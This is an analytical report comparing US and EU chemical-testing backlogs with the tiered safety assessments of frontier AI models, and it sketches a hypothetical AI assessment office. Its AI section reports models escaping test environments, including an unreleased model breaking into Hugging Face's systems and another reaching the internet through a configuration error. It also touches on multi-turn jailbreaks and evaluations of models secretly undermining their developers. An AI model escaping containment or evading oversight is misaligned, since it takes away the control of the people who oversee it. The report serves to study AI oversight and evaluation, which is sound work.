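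People close to the program disagree about the cause. National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) describes testimony from a March 2026 Senate hearing. Richard Engler, testifying for an industry coalition, said companies were supplying enough data. He blamed vague terms in the 2016 law, which had led EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemical safety office when it answered the 2021 audit, said that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year and that the agency needed more resources to carry out changes. Both could be right, since stricter decisions take more work per case and a smaller staff can do less work. EPA's authority to charge companies fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it.

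### Two European programs

The European Union assesses whether pesticide ingredients disrupt hormones as part of its ordinary approval process. A new active ingredient cannot go on sale without approval. Approvals expire, so an older ingredient has to go through the assessment when its maker applies for renewal. But under the EU's 2009 pesticide law, regulators extend an expiring approval if the delay is not the applicant's fault. A delayed assessment therefore keeps a new ingredient off the market but lets an old one stay on sale, as is now the case for conventional pesticides in the United States.

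By the Environmental Protection Network's count, European regulators finished 40 assessments in a little over five years, with 51 more in progress. They finished about 8 a year, slightly fewer than EPA's 9 a year on List 1. But the European assessments went much further, because they concluded whether an ingredient was an endocrine disruptor, and European law bars approval of endocrine disruptors with narrow exceptions. EPA's 52 cases ended with a screening decision, and 18 of them went into a second queue. At 8 a year, European regulators would need about 6 more years to finish the 51 open cases, or less if many were already well advanced.

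A second EU program avoids a large backlog by closely checking only some of the files it receives. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, a company must register a chemical and submit safety data before it makes or imports a tonne or more a year. The company can sell the chemical once the European Chemicals Agency has checked that the file is complete. The agency later runs compliance checks on some files to see whether the data meet the legal requirements, while the chemical stays on the market.

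Lawmakers originally required compliance checks on at least 5 percent of the registrations in each tonnage band, and the EU raised the minimum to 20 percent in 2020. The European Chemicals Agency had until the end of 2023 to meet the new minimum for chemicals in quantities of 100 tonnes or more a year, and it has until the end of 2027 for smaller quantities. If s is the share it must check, the program keeps up as long as s × a is less than its capacity. However, up to 80 percent of registrations may never get a close check. EPA cannot limit its testing to a share of pesticide chemicals, because section 408(p) requires testing of all of them.

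| Program | Completions | Backlog | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDSP | 52 chemicals through Tier 1 in 5.7 years | 1,263 pesticides without Tier 1 in 2020 | Registered pesticides stay on sale |
| US review of new chemicals | 216 notices in fiscal year 2024 | 571 submissions in June 2026, including exemption applications | The chemical stays off the market |
| EU endocrine assessment of pesticides | 40 in about five years | 51 in progress | New ingredients stay off the market, and regulators can extend existing approvals |
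| EU compliance checks | At least 20% of registrations in each tonnage band, by law | Any shortfall from the 20% | The chemical stays on the market |

The completion figures for the two programs measure different kinds of work. A TSCA reviewer usually judges a new industrial chemical from existing data and models, while an EDSP case can involve 11 laboratory tests, including 15 months of work on rats. TSCA's higher output is therefore weak evidence that its stricter default makes reviewers faster.

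### Whether keeping a product off the market speeds up its assessment

In principle, requiring testing before sale should speed it up, because a company that cannot sell until the work is done has a reason to send good data promptly and press the government for more reviewers. A company whose product is already on sale gains nothing from a quick answer and may lose its market.

The chemical industry publicly counts overdue cases, and in early 2026 Republicans in both houses of Congress released draft bills to speed up the reviews. The EDSP had no comparable group pressing it to move faster. Its second tier made no progress for six years before an outside audit described what had happened, because most of the people who bore the risk did not know there was a queue.

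There is less evidence that the pressure shortened the wait. About 458 notices were pending in late 2016 and 453 in May 2026. According to a 2023 Government Accountability Office report cited in The New Lede's *Senate Republicans draft bill aimed to speed up new chemical reviews*, EPA met the 90-day deadline less than 10 percent of the time.

The backlog fell sharply once, from 574 notices in 2018 to 249 in 2020. In those years, companies submitted about half as many notices as before, and the share of completed notices in which EPA allowed the chemical onto the market without restrictions rose from 16 percent in 2018 to 66 percent in 2019. When that share fell again, EPA completed fewer notices and the backlog returned. Restricting a chemical takes more work than allowing it without restrictions, so an agency under pressure to finish can save time by restricting fewer. But the mix of chemicals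 may also have changed, so these figures do not prove that EPA reduced the backlog by lowering its standards.

A strict default creates pressure that can lead to either more capacity or a weaker test. Some current proposals would weaken the test. The Senate draft would create review tiers and replace a requirement that a chemical "will not present" an unreasonable risk with one that it "is not likely to". According to The New Lede, critics also object that a narrower definition of a chemical's uses would keep EPA from considering unforeseen effects. In 2026, Congress was considering both changes to the test and cuts in EPA's funding.

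The American Chemistry Council argues that long and unpredictable reviews lead companies to develop new chemicals abroad, and it cites a drop in notices since 2016. That comparison exaggerates the drop because EPA's 2016 figure includes notices it already had when the law changed, but companies now submit fewer than half as many as in 2017. EPA's figures do not show how much of the decline the delays caused. If applicants stay away because the queue is long, the queue stops growing, and a program with too little capacity can look stable.

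Keeping a new chemical off the market during review can harm the public as well as companies, because if it is safer than the one it would replace, people remain exposed to the older one. Engler told the Senate committee that EPA restricts even some biodegradable substances that it lists elsewhere as safer ingredients. The problem is larger for pesticides already in use, since farmers rely on them and a sudden ban on every unassessed product would remove hundreds at once.

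The strict default clearly achieved coverage, since a new chemical that went through the standard review could no longer reach the market without an EPA determination. EPA made 1,826 of these determinations between June 2016 and July 2025. It allowed 1,016 of the chemicals with restrictions and 787 without. It kept only 23 off the market, and a court later struck down nine of those orders. For most applicants, the main burden has been the wait and the conditions that followed it.

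## Where AI assessments use tiers and where they are delayed

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, also test them in stages. They run cheap automated tests on each new model and sometimes follow up with slower studies by experts. Like a new industrial chemical in the United States, a new model usually stays off the market until it has been assessed, but the assessor is usually the company that wants to sell it. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, developers were still doing much of the testing in-house in November 2026.

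### Four current frameworks

Three large developers have published rules for this work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, follows its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, follows its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it rewrote that February. Companies can also sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI law.

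| Framework | First tier | What triggers the second tier | Who runs the second tier | Deadline | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated tests of every covered model before release | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group asks for deeper study | OpenAI, with outside evaluators when available | None | At the High level, no release until safeguards are ready; at Critical, no further development either |
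| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests | A score reaches an alert threshold | Google DeepMind, with outside experts as needed | None fixed | A model at a critical level waits for an approved safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough |
| Anthropic | Tests that feed into a Risk Report | Conditions in the policy, or a request from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside reviewers | A Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic decides, and no longer implies that it would pause on its own |
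| EU code | Lighter tests at trigger points | The company plans to sell the model, or the model's risk changes materially | The company, with independent evaluators if it can find qualified ones | Before the model goes on sale | The company does not sell a model whose risks it judges unacceptable |

### What triggers deeper study

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: cyberattacks, speeding up AI research, and help with biological and chemical weapons. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a new, highly dangerous one.

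The automated tests measure proxies for these dangers, such as whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. OpenAI sets a warning score for each test in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which can include attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies and outside evaluations.

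A high score therefore does not automatically send a model to the second tier. The group weighs all the evidence, much as EPA's reviewers did with the Tier 1 results, and sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a designee. That person makes the final decision and can do so without the group, although OpenAI's board can reverse it. EPA's second tier stalled at a similar point, after scientists had made their recommendations but before the agency's leaders issued orders.

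OpenAI moved toward automated tests in 2025 because it was releasing models more often. It planned periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests were still reliable, so a missed deep dive would leave doubt about both the model and the tests.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California and EU requirements, OpenAI interprets capability tests much as EPA interpreted Tier 1. A test can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. OpenAI is more cautious than EPA about low scores and treats a model's score as a lower bound, because people may later find better tools and methods for drawing out what the model can do.

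Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for its tests so that it gets a warning before a model reaches a critical capability level, at which the model could cause severe harm without added protections. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a broader assessment built on these tests, in which staff identify risks, analyze the model's capabilities and decide whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added a set of tracked capability levels in certain fields. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that update, welcomes the new levels but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

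Anthropic's earlier policy had two explicit tiers. A quick preliminary assessment led to a comprehensive one if the model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown at least fourfold since the last comprehensive assessment, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. The 2026 policy relies instead on scheduled Risk Reports, so a review can begin without anyone first deciding that a model looks suspicious. EPA's registration review has the same advantage, but a pesticide can wait years for review, while Anthropic's reviews are a few months apart.

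On April 29, 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This is useful because the trust does not run Anthropic's business. The policy that sets these rules went from version 3.0 in February to version 3.4 by July 8, so anyone comparing two assessments from 2026 has to check which version applied to each.

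Under the EU code, a company uses lighter tests during development and does a full assessment before it puts the model on the market. Every six months, OpenAI checks whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception saves work on a model that will soon no longer be OpenAI's most capable, but people may keep using that model after the new one comes out.

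### What happens to a model in the meantime

OpenAI's rules are clearer for a model that has crossed a threshold than for one whose status is uncertain. OpenAI starts preparing safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, but its framework does not explicitly require a release to wait for a deep dive.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

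Anthropic faced the same pressure when it rewrote its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the work, acknowledges that the older policy easily gave the impression that Anthropic would pause even if its competitors did not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. EPA's missed settlement deadlines support that view, but the deadlines also let outsiders see how late the agency was. Outsiders have less to measure a developer against when it replaces a firm commitment with its own judgment.

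OpenAI has since taken the opposite approach. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes three stages: research in isolated computer systems, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI writes that its new requirements slow releases, and it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its standards.

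### Tests that someone still has to build

A second tier can stall because the right test does not exist, as EPA's did while the agency validated the wildlife studies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had this problem with long tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR called measurements beyond that length unreliable. It could tell that a model had reached at least 16 hours, but not how far past that the model could go.

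Long tasks are slow to build because people have to do them first. If METR timed three people on each of 50 new 40-hour tasks, that would take 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years for one full-time employee, before a model attempted any of them. A larger team could finish sooner, but models would be improving in the meantime.

Some risks have no agreed scale. OpenAI's governance framework covers four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation, such as election interference. It divides the first three into tiers of increasing capability, although it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, so no score in that category can trigger a second tier. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing beforehand.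 That may be true, because an influence campaign depends on how people use a model over time, but it means people are exposed before anyone measures the effect.

Existing tests can also measure the wrong thing. Business Standard reports that Anthropic argued in a paper published on November 13, 2026, that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model may refuse a harmful request at first but comply after the user rephrases it several times or gradually changes the context. A single-prompt screen would miss this even if it ran quickly.

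Unlike EPA, AI developers can use a new test the day it is ready, without validating it first. This is an advantage, but it means a company may rely on a test when nobody knows how well it works.

### Confirmation that takes longer than a model's lead

Confirmatory testing can be slow in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting tasks that together modeled producing a virus in a laboratory.

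In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the internet group. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

This is reassuring but not strong evidence about the models of mid-2025. With so few completions, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the completion rate. A larger trial could narrow the range, but it would need more laboratory space and more time.

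Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about eight months after the trial began. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmark results into one capability index, found that a model stays at the top of the index for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the top model would change about five times during an eight-month study.

A pesticide remains the same chemical for decades, so a late test result still describes the product on sale, whereas a late result on an AI model may describe one that most people no longer use. If the 2025 models had clearly helped novices, regulators could still reasonably assume that more capable successors would too. A negative result is weaker evidence about newer models, which may be able to do what the tested ones could not. No comparable trial using 2026 models appears to have been published.

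Companies keep selling models that have lost the top position, and a trial of one can inform decisions about the people still using it. The seven-week figure shows how soon a study stops describing the most capable model, which is the one most likely to pose a new danger.

### Tests that are dangerous to run

In 2026, testing itself began to cause delays. That July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models from several leading developers had escaped their test environments in recent incidents. To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, evaluators have to let it try one, so they need an environment it cannot escape.

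OpenAI stopped much of this work while it built better environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models that OpenAI intended to release. In August, OpenAI still had not moved a significant number of training and evaluation jobs to more secure systems. It gave priority to safety work, which was sensible because the tests would otherwise have competed with product development for those systems.

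Testing stopped again after another escape on September 20, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Halting the evaluations delayed evidence about the models, but the models didn't become more capable in the meantime because training had stopped too. During EPA's delays, by contrast, the pesticides stayed on sale.

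Secure environments limit how much testing an AI program can do, just as laboratories limit a chemical program. An AI company can build these environments faster than EPA could validate a fish study, but it also has to check them constantly. OpenAI, for example, now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its test systems.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

OpenAI has restricted a model without waiting for a trial like Hong's. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and added the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. According to its governance framework, OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

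If OpenAI had waited for the trial, it would have had no answer until the system had been in use for about seven months, and that answer would have been ambiguous. The trial could not exclude a substantial benefit to novices, so the result does not show that OpenAI was wrong to add safeguards.

In 2026, OpenAI applied the same approach to GPT-6 Astra, this time for cyberattacks. Under its framework, a model is Critical in this field if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

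| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| August 18 | Reported the two-week training pause and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| September 3 | Released Astra with stronger protections |

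OpenAI explained the first decision in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and the second in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached the third after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations. Confirmation took 25 days, and the stricter controls were already in force during that time.

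Confirmation was faster in cyber than in biology, largely because cyber tests run on computers. Evaluators can repeat them overnight without recruiting novices or waiting for cells to grow. A program that assesses both kinds of risk should therefore expect very different throughput for each.

OpenAI released Astra two days after the finding, on the grounds that it had added sufficient protections, which it described in *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. On November 5, OpenAI released a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers and also rated it Critical.

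Later evidence suggests that the rating was not excessive. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber helped researchers develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. These are the company's own figures for a model built to find security flaws, so they are only indirect evidence about Astra.

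OpenAI had expected in 2025 to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but on August 18, 11 days after the warning about Astra, Axios reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work that did not meet its new controls and let other work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as the slowdown the framework required. Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether the controls it introduced in August counted as adequate safeguards, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

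Acting early also has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might block some legitimate work. Help Net Security reports that expanded monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and that tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research. These drawbacks give the company a reason to find out whether a precaution is necessary. But if a company accepts them as permanent, it may never run the confirmatory study that would show whether the original warning was right, because the safeguards already protect users and a positive result would change nothing.

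### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can check a result that a company has an interest in getting. But both OpenAI's framework and the EU code allow for a shortage of evaluators. OpenAI promises to work with third parties on deeper tests when they are "available and feasible". The EU code generally requires independent evaluators, but lets a company proceed without them if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, provided it accounts for the extra uncertainty. If evaluators are scarce, the second-tier check may be skipped rather than delayed, so the shortage would not show up as a backlog.

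Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute provide some testing capacity, but however many testers they hire, they cannot test a model that its developer withholds. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

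Private evaluators have gained more access since then. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI announced its first four agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organization will do:

| Evaluator | Subject of its work at OpenAI |
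|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Apollo's project shows roughly how much work one assessment takes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people will spend four months on it and publish two reports. They will examine four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for undermining their developers.

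About seven models reach the top of Epoch's index each year. If a team of six could do three such assessments a year, two or three teams, or 12 to 18 people, could assess them all. This estimate is optimistic because it covers one kind of risk, ignores models that never reach the top, and assumes that developers give evaluators what they need from the first day. Even so, it suggests that staffing is not the main obstacle. Each assessment would still take more than twice as long as a typical model stays at the top, and the evaluators would need access to every developer.

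Critics of OpenAI's program have focused on access. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised evaluators access like an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

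The terms on publication are better than those on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

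A dispute over scope followed within weeks. According to El Badil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an Arabic-language report, a senior Apollo researcher complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to one part of the training of a single model. An OpenAI employee replied that this part was the model's full training run. The report is secondhand and leaves the disagreement unresolved. A narrow scope could let evaluators finish on time without answering the main question, in which case a count of completed assessments would overstate what outsiders had learned.

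Who pays and chooses the evaluators is a separate concern. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. OpenAI selected all four of its evaluators and could choose others next time. Companies also pay for the tests in EPA's program, but the agency chooses them.

Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. If the lead on Epoch's index keeps changing about every seven weeks, roughly eight more models will hold it between late 2026 and the start of 2028.

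## Designing a tiered AI assessment that reaches its second tier

Suppose a public office has to assess new AI models in two tiers. Developers send it a new version of each of 10 model families about every 13 weeks, or 40 versions a year. In the first tier, staff run automated tests that take a few days. In the second, a team of specialists spends six weeks on each flagged model, drawing out everything it can do and testing its safeguards.

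Writers on AI policy have often compared model testing with drug approval, but apparently not with the EDSP. The lessons drawn here for AI are therefore inferences from EPA's experience, and the office and its workload are hypothetical.

### Which tests are good enough to start with

EPA held back its whole Tier 1 battery until the slowest test was ready. That took about a decade, long enough for each of the office's model families to go through about 40 versions. The office could start much sooner with a lower standard: a second team can repeat each test from written instructions, the test separates models known to have a dangerous ability from weaker ones, and the office knows how large a problem the test could miss.

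*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) takes that last condition from drug trials. Regulators once treated a small trial with no observed harm as evidence that a drug was safe. After failures such as thalidomide, they began to require trials with a plan fixed in advance and enough participants to detect a harm. The paper argues that an AI laboratory can also work out before an evaluation what claims the result will support.

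Under a standard statistical rule, if a model refuses all *n* independent harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 refusals, the office can claim a failure rate below 1 percent. To claim less than one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 refusals. Even then, the claim covers only requests like those in the test, and an attacker will look for other kinds.

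The office can also check a quick screen against a full test, as *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) did for personality traits in two openly available language models. In the full test, researchers tried to push a model toward a trait by altering its internal activity in 30 ways, which took about 13 hours on a graphics processor for each trait. In the quick screen, they scored the unaltered model's answers to 20 to 40 prompts. The two agreed on 95 of 105 traits, and the screen would have let the researchers skip the full test for about half of the traits. Only one of the ten disagreements was the more serious kind, in which they would have skipped a full test they needed.

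They could count these errors because they had run the full test on every trait, including the ones the screen would have skipped. EPA never ran Tier 2 tests on the chemicals it cleared after Tier 1. Personality traits are probably easier to score than the ability to plan a cyberattack, so the office should not expect the same accuracy.

Starting early can give false reassurance. The proposal *AI Model Registries* (2024) called this safety-washing, where the public believes a model is safe even though the tests were too insensitive to show it. Publishing what each test could have missed reduces the problem, though it also makes the office's results look less impressive. If a test is still provisional after two years and nobody has estimated its error rate, the office has stopped validating it.

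### When a model goes to the second tier

EPA settled its criteria before the Tier 1 data arrived, then set them aside once it knew which chemicals it had flagged. The office should commit to its criteria, including how it will handle a borderline score, before it tests a model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that would suit the office. The developer runs in-depth tests if preliminary ones cannot rule out a hazardous capability, so an inconclusive result sends a model to the second tier. If the rule required positive evidence of danger, the office could clear a model because a test had broken down.

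*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researcher Righetti, who, like OpenAI, does not treat a high score as proof of danger. A model may answer questions about biology and still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon. Righetti gave a randomized trial with non-experts as an example of a more conclusive test, and Hong and colleagues later ran such a trial for laboratory work.

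A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. The developer's in-depth tests include better prompts, extra training and software tools, which can reveal abilities that a quick test misses. The office's criteria should therefore specify how much effort testers must make, as well as the score.

A cautious rule flags more models and so requires more second-tier testing. Fixed criteria also go out of date, and developers may train their models to do well on tests they know about. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, addresses the problem of training to known tests by telling several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models",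 the ones the government wants to examine before release.

Keeping the criteria secret makes the test harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether officials moved the threshold after a result came in. The office could give an outside auditor a dated copy of its criteria and publish it later. It could still change the criteria for future models. If it applied new criteria to old results, it would have to apply them to every model, including those it had cleared. An auditor should be suspicious of any change that closely follows an unwelcome result and reduces the number of flags.

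### How many second-tier teams to fund

In 2021 the EDSP had money for at least seven staff but employed about four, and EPA had not ordered the program's Tier 2 studies. The AI assessment office can estimate its staffing needs before it opens. If it flags 35 percent of its 40 models, the same share of List 1 chemicals that EPA escalated, it will need to do 14 deep assessments a year. A team that spends six weeks on each can complete about 8.7 a year.

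| Teams | Assessments per year | Backlog if the office flags 35% (14 a year) | Backlog if it flags 50% (20 a year) | Average time from flag to result at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | Grows by 5.3 a year | Grows by 11.3 a year | 38 weeks for a model flagged at the end of the first year, and rising |
| 2 | 17.3 | Stable | Grows by 2.7 a year | 17 weeks |
| 3 | 26 | Stable | Stable | 7 weeks |

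The times for two and three teams come from a standard formula for teams that share one queue. It assumes that flags arrive at random and that assessment lengths vary widely around the six-week average. If every assessment took exactly six weeks, models would wait about half as long for a team.

Two teams can keep up as long as the office flags fewer than 43 percent of its models. But they would be busy 81 percent of the time, and a flagged model would wait 11 weeks on average before a team started on it. A third team would cut that wait to about one week. It would also help the office handle years with unusually many flags. Even at a true rate of 35 percent, chance alone would produce 18 or more flags in about one year in eight, and two teams could not complete that many.

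With three teams, specialists would spend almost half their time on something other than flagged models. A finance ministry might reasonably call this waste, or prefer to spend the money on better first-tier tests. But the office can use the time to recheck models it has cleared.

Both inputs are uncertain. No AI developer appears to publish an escalation rate, and EPA's 35 percent figure came from pesticides. The office could put its first 10 models through both tiers regardless of their scores. This would take two teams about 30 weeks and would roughly estimate the flag rate and the number of dangerous models that the screen misses.

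The length of an assessment matters just as much. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR's pilot of such work inside a developer took three weeks, but covered only some of the subjects the paper proposes. If each assessment took four months, as Apollo Research planned for its project at OpenAI, the office would need five teams to keep up with 14 a year.

The office also has to protect its funding. In explaining why the EDSP stalled, EPA mentions repeated presidential budget proposals to eliminate the program's funding. A fee on every model submitted, reserved for the second tier, would make the budget grow with the workload, but it would also make the office financially dependent on the companies it assesses. If the time between a flag and the start of an assessment lengthens for two quarters in a row, the office needs another team or a shorter assessment.

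### Models replaced while they wait

By the time a 38-week result arrives, the developer has already replaced the tested model twice and is about to replace it again. With two teams, the average result would still arrive four weeks after the next version is released. With three, it would arrive about six weeks before that release, early enough to affect how the developer sells the model.

If the office closes a case whenever a developer replaces the model, its backlog will look small no matter how few models it can assess. With one team, about five of the 14 models it flags each year would be replaced before they were assessed. The office should count these separately and carry the flag over to the next version until someone shows that the new version lacks the suspected ability. This burdens a developer that has already fixed the problem, but a short test can remove the flag.

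The office could also assess a model family once and then look only at what changes. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a similar division of work for medical AI. Developers first run a standardized evaluation of the base model, the general system they later adapt for particular uses. They then evaluate each product in the setting where people will use it, sometimes with a pilot or a gradual release. The paper cites Google's Gemini 4 as an example of the base-model stage.

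Suppose the 14 flagged versions belong to six families. The office gives the first flagged version in each family a full six-week assessment and each of the other eight a two-week check of what has changed. This takes 52 team-weeks (6 × 6 + 8 × 2) instead of 84, which would occupy one team for the whole year or two teams for half their time.

Small changes can add up to a large one, and a developer can make an old model much more capable by connecting it to new tools. The office would therefore need to require a new full assessment after a certain amount of change, as Anthropic's earlier policy did. If no two-week check ever leads to a full assessment, the checks are probably too shallow.

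### Accepting evidence that already exists

The office should check whether someone has already done a deep assessment before starting one. EPA refused most requests to use existing studies in place of new Tier 1 tests, and it explained its standards too late to help companies. In its 2023 strategy, EPA acknowledged that some companies may have produced endocrine data for regulators in other countries and never sent it to the agency.

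The AI equivalent would include a developer's own deep studies, work by outside evaluators and results from government institutes abroad. If five of the 14 flagged models came with good evidence that a team could verify in a week each, the office would need 59 team-weeks instead of 84. Two teams would then be busy 57 percent of the time instead of 81 percent.

Much of this evidence would be difficult to judge now. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that developers' reports on their models differ widely in the details they give about evaluations. The office should publish its requirements before the first submission. It would at least need to know the exact model version, whether the safeguards were on, what tools and how many attempts the testers allowed, and who paid the testers.

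A developer may also submit only its reassuring results. The office could require a list of every deep study the developer has begun on the model, including unfinished ones. It could accept evidence of danger immediately but repeat part of any study that appears to clear a model. EPA treated positive and negative studies differently for a similar reason.

An acceptance rate near 100 percent suggests that the office is approving whatever developers send. A rate near zero suggests that its guidance is unclear or that it does not really intend to use outside work. The office should also compare the time it spends reviewing old studies with the time a new study would take, because EPA's review of existing data took up about one of the two years that companies had for testing.

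### A deadline and a default outcome

The pesticides that EPA recommended for Tier 2 stayed on sale, and EPA had no deadline for testing them. The White House order sets a time limit for AI models but no consequence if the government misses it. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. At the end of that period, they may release it to those partners even if the government has not finished.

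The Just Security opinion article *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The hypothetical office could not complete a six-week assessment in 30 days even if it began immediately. With three teams it would usually finish within 90 days, but with two it would take 17 weeks on average.

A default between unrestricted sale and a complete ban would probably work best. Once a model was flagged, the developer could offer it only to vetted customers, or to everyone with the risky functions turned off, much as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber features. The limits would stay until the office finished its assessment, so a developer that sent information late would prolong the limits on its own product. If the office itself missed the deadline, it would have to publish the reason and let an approved outside evaluator take over the case.

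This rule would delay public access to some useful models. People who defend computer systems, for example, might have to wait for tools that could help them find flaws before attackers do. The White House order rejects mandatory licensing and describes the administration's aim as avoiding "overly burdensome regulation".

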